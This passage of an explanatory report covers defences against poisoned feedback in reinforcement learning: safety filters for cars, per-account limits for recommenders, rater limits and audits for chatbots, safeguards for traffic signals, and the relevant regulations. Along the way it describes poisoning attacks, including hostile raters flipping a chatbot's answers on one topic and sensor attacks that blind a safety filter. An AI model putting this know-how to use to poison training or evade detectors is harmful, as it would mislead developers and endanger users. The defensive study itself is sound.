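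All these proofs assume that the training software works as intended. Wu and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can modify the training algorithm. An insider with that access could also change the program that counts the votes.

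## What protection each application needs

A robotaxi company has to prevent individual crashes, a video service has to limit how many people see a video that someone paid to promote, and a city has to keep a few dishonest drivers from delaying everyone else. Regret bounds limit the total reward an attacker can destroy, and certificates show how many poisoned records a decision can withstand, but neither quite meets these needs.

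### Driving: limiting what the car may do

Even one crash is too many, so a useful guarantee for self-driving cars has to hold in every situation, whatever rewards the cars learned from. The certificates for simulated driving fall well short of this because they cover only single decisions. Engineers can get closer by limiting the car's actions instead of its learning.

A safety filter is a separate program between the learned policy and the car's pedals. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. One common design uses a control barrier function, which combines a formula for the car's safety margin with a limit on how fast that margin can shrink.

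The earlier example of two cars travelling at 25 metres per second shows how it works. The front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the car behind can brake at only 6 and reacts half a second late. If *g* is the gap, *v* the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the front car, the safety margin is

$$h = g - \left(\frac{v}{2} + \frac{v^2}{12} - \frac{u^2}{16}\right)$$

The bracket is the gap the car behind needs to avoid a collision if the front car brakes as hard as it can. At 25 metres per second this is 25.5 metres, so a gap of 30 metres leaves a margin of 4.5. Many times a second, the filter does the following:

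1. It measures the gap and the front car's motion, and calculates *h*.
2. It takes the acceleration the policy proposes and calculates how fast *h* would change as a result.
3. It accepts the proposal if *h* would shrink by no more than *kh* per second, where *k* is a constant the engineers choose.
4. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest acceleration that meets this condition.

With *k* at 0.5, a margin of 4.5 metres may shrink by at most about 2.2 metres per second. Suppose the front car holds its speed and a poisoned policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to close the gap. A faster car needs more room to stop, so this would shrink the margin by 4.7 metres per second. The filter therefore limits the acceleration to 0.48 metres per second squared. When the margin reaches zero, the filter allows no acceleration. If the front car then brakes at full strength, the filter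 makes the car brake at 5.4 metres per second squared, which is within its ability.

Under this rule, the margin after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−kt). It can approach zero but never become negative, provided the measurements are right and the car responds as the formula assumes. This guarantee does not depend on rewards, so the car that false rewards had taught to follow at 20 metres would still stay at least 25.5 metres back at this speed.

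*Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Lohrasbi's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, develops a control barrier function that supervises the throttle and brake together. The function gently adjusts unsafe actions and subtracts a penalty from the reward during training, so that the policy learns to avoid danger. Lohrasbi reports better safety under disturbances, adversarial inputs and risky manoeuvres. But because the function also affects the reward, if a false reading kept it from detecting a danger, the policy would receive neither the correction nor the penalty.

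Lohrasbi also designed an attack that makes a trained agent perceive dangerous situations as safe. The attack seriously impaired the agent's performance at adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. A filter that relied on the same false perception would fail in the same way. In the example, a sensor that overstates the gap by 10 metres would let the car come within 15.5 metres of the one ahead while the filter calculated a margin of zero. If the front car then braked hard, the car behind would hit it.

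If engineers know that a reading can be wrong by at most 10 metres, they can subtract 10 from *h*, but then every car has to leave 10 metres more room. A second sensor of a different type, such as radar alongside a camera, is usually better. If the filter uses the shorter of the two readings, an attacker can cause a collision only by making both too long. They could still make one too short and force the car to brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous when someone is close behind. With three independent sensors, the filter can use the middle reading, so an attacker has to fool two sensors to cause either a collision or unnecessary braking.

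A safety filter also covers only the hazards that engineers have put into a formula. The filter above would not stop a car from running a red light or turning left whenever it met a trigger. Its assumptions can be wrong even without an attacker. If worn tyres reduced the car's braking from 6 to 5 metres per second squared, the car would need a gap of 35.9 metres, and the filter would let it come 10 metres too close.

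### Checking rewards and testing updates

Poisoned training is still worth preventing because filters don't cover every situation. The most direct method is to remeasure some rewards with an instrument the attacker can't reach. In the earlier example, the attacker had to falsify about 6% of the readings to shorten the learned gap by 10 metres. If engineers remeasured 50 readings chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

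Engineers need to check more recordings when an attacker falsifies a smaller share of them. If only 0.1% are false, they would need to check about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. So they should check a larger share of rare situations, such as near-crashes, where a few false records do the most damage.

Tests before each update can catch problems that nobody noticed in the data. Engineers can run the old and new policies through the same recorded scenes and examine every scene where they act differently. If the new policy made a car follow 10 metres closer, for example, the comparison would show it. The test needs to use measurements that don't come from the simulator used in training.

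Testing alone can't provide the guarantee that self-driving cars need. A new policy would have to drive about 3 million miles without a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that it makes one less than once in a million miles. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, so the test would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared.

### Recommendation: what an attacker's accounts can buy

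A recommendation service needs to limit how many extra people see an item because of an attack. A useful guarantee would state the maximum for an attacker with 1,000 accounts or 1,000 euros. PORE comes closest among the methods with proofs, but it doesn't limit how widely an attacker can promote one item.

The simplest protection is to limit each account's influence. In the earlier example, 23 false clicks were enough to push item B ahead after 1,000 real views. One account can supply all 23 if the service counts repeated clicks, but the attacker needs 23 accounts if the service counts only one click per account on each item.

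Whether that matters depends on what accounts cost. If an attacker spends *M* euros on accounts that cost *c* each, and each account can add at most *w* to an item's count, then

$$\text{false feedback} \le \frac{wM}{c}$$

Investigace.cz paid about 0.3 cents per like. At that price, the 22,000 false clicks needed against a million real views would cost about 66 euros. Limiting the clicks from each account does little while accounts are nearly free. If the service made each account cost one euro, perhaps by requiring a separate phone number, the same attack would cost 22,000 euros.

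Services can also learn more slowly from new accounts. Suppose an account's feedback counts for 1% on its first day and gains a percentage point a day until it reaches 100%. Twenty-three accounts on their tenth day would then count as only 2.3 full accounts. This stops an attacker who needs results quickly, but not one who has accounts that are already years old, as in Romania. It also delays the influence of honest newcomers, which is a drawback when a service is expanding into a new country.

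An operator can limit an attacker's influence more strictly by choosing whose feedback counts. It could show each new item to 10,000 established accounts picked at random and decide from their reactions alone how widely to recommend it. If 5,000 of the service's million accounts were fake, the group would include about 50 of them, and hardly ever more than 75. Even 75 could raise the item's click rate by less than one percentage point. The attacker would need about 22,000 accounts across the service to gain the 2.2% share of views that put B ahead, however few people had seen B.

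The attacker's accounts lose most of their power here because they can't concentrate on one item. But the guarantee covers only this first decision. Fake users can still affect later recommendations if those depend on ordinary clicks. The guarantee also doesn't exclude real supporters who follow a campaign's instructions, like the volunteers in Romania, although they can't all choose to join the group.

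### Finding fake accounts without punishing real users

Detection makes an attack even more expensive, because the attacker has to replace the accounts it removes. But real users vastly outnumber fake ones, so even a low error rate can flag many real people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 5,000 fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the 995,000 genuine ones. It flags 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the accounts it flags are genuine.

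For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine user in 2,000. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that anomaly detectors in cybersecurity also need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. Published detectors for recommenders can do far worse than the one in this example, and the one tested against AlignPoison did about as well as guessing.

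An operator who only wants clean rewards can give flagged accounts' feedback less weight instead of banning them. If each flagged account's feedback counted for a tenth as much, the 5,000 fake accounts would have the influence of 950 at full weight, and genuine users as a group would lose about 0.9% of their influence. Wrongly flagged people could still use the service normally. A fairly inaccurate detector is therefore useful for training, even if it would be unacceptable for deleting accounts. However, if most of the wrongly flagged users belonged to one group, the system would learn less about that group's tastes.

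### Rated systems: a limit for each rater and topic

For a chatbot trained on people's judgements, the main danger is that a few raters change its answers on one topic. Operators therefore need to limit each rater's influence on each topic. The guarantees described earlier against flipped labels limit the change in the policy as a whole, and they are weak for topics with few labels.

A limit on the number of labels from each rater needs to apply per topic, because an attacker would use all the labels allowed under an overall limit on one topic. In the earlier example, honest raters preferred answer *a* by 14 to 6, and ten hostile labels reversed the result. If each rater could supply only two labels on a topic, one attacker could change the count only to 14 to 8, and it would take five hostile raters to put *b* ahead.

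Developers can also assign comparisons to raters at random. If 1% of raters are hostile and none can choose what they judge, about 1% of the labels on each topic will be hostile. Ten hostile labels out of 30 would then be almost impossible. Paid rating can work this way, but a thumbs-up button can't, because users vote on conversations they started, as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* did.

Developers can expose dishonest raters by mixing in audit questions, which experts have already answered, and checking who gets them wrong. A rater who lies on 20% of all questions has only about a 1% chance of answering 20 audit questions honestly. But a rater who lies on ten questions out of 1,000 has a 60% chance of passing 50 random audit questions.

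If all ten lies concern one topic, two or three audit questions on that topic will probably catch the liar. The developer therefore has to guess what attackers might want to change, and replace the questions before raters learn to recognise them. Audits work only for questions with a settled answer, so on matters of taste the developer has to rely mainly on the limit on each rater's labels.

### Traffic signals: a stated share of false reporters

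A city that lets connected cars influence its traffic lights needs to know how many vehicles can send false reports without seriously delaying others. The guarantee might be that if up to 5% of vehicles do so, nobody else's average wait rises by more than 10%. None of the traffic studies described earlier proves such a guarantee. In the Monaco simulation, about 6% of vehicles colluded, and everyone else's average wait rose by 62%.

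How far false reports can inflate the traffic count depends on how many vehicles one car can claim to be. If 6% of cars send false reports and each poses as ten vehicles, the reported total is about 54% too high. If the city issues exactly one certificate per car and keeps owners from copying it, these cars can no longer inflate the total, but they can still report false locations.

An independent count of cars helps even when certificates fail. In the example with eight cars on the main road and three on the side street, one liar made the side street's queue look 12 cars long. A camera accurate to within two cars would show at most five on the side street and at least six on the main road. If the controller ignored any reported vehicles above the camera's count, the main road would keep its green light.

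Engineers can also put fixed rules around a learned controller, as a safety filter does for a car. For example, a rule might give every waiting driver a green light within 90 seconds, regardless of the reports. This limits the harm to any one driver, however many reporters lie. But it still allows long delays where the normal wait is five seconds, so a city would still want to simulate increasing numbers of false reporters and publish the share at which waits become unacceptable.

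| Application | Guarantee needed | Nearest that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | No dangerous action in any situation, whatever the car learned | Safety filters for hazards such as following distance | Protection when the filter's own sensors are false, and formulas for other hazards |
| Recommendation | A maximum number of extra viewers per 1,000 accounts or 1,000 euros | PORE's proof that some items stay on each person's list | A limit on how widely an attacker can promote one item |
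| Chatbots trained on ratings | A maximum change per rater on each topic | Limits on the effect of flipped labels in simple models | Protection for topics with few labels or no agreed answer |
| Traffic signals | A maximum extra wait for a stated share of false reporters | Simulated attacks and fixed maximum waits | A proof, or an agreed test, for learned controllers |

### Filters or robust learning?

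Most of these protections stop false feedback before the system learns from it, or limit what the system can do afterwards. Robust learning algorithms may not be worth the trouble, because they can require 50 times as much training and many of their proofs cover only simple learners, whereas a filter can work with an existing system.

Filters can also reduce the total tampering C, which robust learning can't do. Even the best robust methods lose an amount that grows with C. In the earlier example of 10,000 false rewards in a million, a filter that removed 90% of them would cut that part of the loss from about 10,000 to 1,000, about the same as the ordinary loss from learning without tampering. Filters also strain the attacker's budget. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers have to pay for every piece of false data and keep it inconspicuous, which limits how much they can send.

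Attackers adapt, as they did when they replaced hand-made fake profiles with optimised ones. NIST describes a similar history in the neighbouring field of test-time attacks, where researchers repeatedly published defences they had tested only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks later broke those defences. The filter that X uses for note raters also failed in simulations once bad raters became common enough. An operator may not notice such a failure, because alarms become less frequent whether attackers have learned to evade the filter or have stopped attacking.

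Robust learning is most valuable when the filter fails. If the filter's success rate fell from 90% to 10%, C would rise from 1,000 to 9,000. The guaranteed limit on a robust learner's loss would rise roughly in proportion, whereas an ordinary learner might permanently discard the best option after a few well-timed pieces of false feedback. For a recommender, it makes sense to start with limits on each account, add a detector, and then use robust learning where the model is simple enough. Per-account limits and random selection are harder to evade than detectors because they don't depend on recognising the attacker, who can get around them only by getting more accounts.

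### What the rules require

No current rule discussed here requires a measured level of resistance to poisoning. Some require companies to deal with closely related attacks but let the companies or the authorities decide how much protection is enough.

The main rule for cars is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and must assess a long list of threats before an authority approves a vehicle. The list includes false messages, one attacker posing as many vehicles, tampered sensors and dishonest staff with access to company servers. The regulation suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data.

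The regulation sets no numerical threshold. Each national authority adopts its own "minimum performance levels" and shares them with the others. The list of threats doesn't mention training data, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer that retrained its driving policy on new recordings would have to report the retraining as a change affecting cybersecurity. The threats from false messages concern those a vehicle receives, and a traffic signal that receives false messages from vehicles is outside the regulation's scope. The version described here took effect in January 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), officials were still discussing amendments in May 2026, including proposals on fleet operators and converted vehicles.

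A newer set of UN rules specifically covers driverless cars. Countries adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The proposal for one of them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests, monitoring after release, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the car is safe. Regulators chose this approach over a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which discusses the January draft. A manufacturer's safety case could include evidence about poisoning, such as results from the independent checks of rewards described above.

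The EU's AI Act explicitly covers poisoning. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its future inputs. Providers have to declare how accurate a system is, but not how much poisoning it can withstand. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

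The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* puts AI that adjusts traffic lights in the first group. Software that only analyses traffic without changing the signals is not high-risk.

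Article 15 of the AI Act applies to cars only indirectly, although the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* uses lane assistance as an example of a safety component. The Act amends the EU's vehicle approval law so that the Commission has to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The Digital Services Act matters more for ordinary video recommenders than the AI Act, which doesn't list them as high-risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including how "inauthentic use" affects those risks. They must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing their recommender systems, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Digital Services Act doesn't specify how many fake accounts a recommender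 should withstand. The Commission's proceedings against TikTok over election risks could clarify what counts as reasonable.

In the United States, NIST's classification sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they target. It separates data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model or sends it malicious updates, as in federated learning. Engineers can use these shared terms to state which attacks they have defended against. Using the classification is voluntary, and NIST does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

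The standards for the AI Act could still introduce measured levels of protection. They will explain how providers can comply, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them. A standard for traffic lights could specify a simulated city in which 5% of vehicles each pose as ten, and set a maximum increase in everyone else's waiting time.
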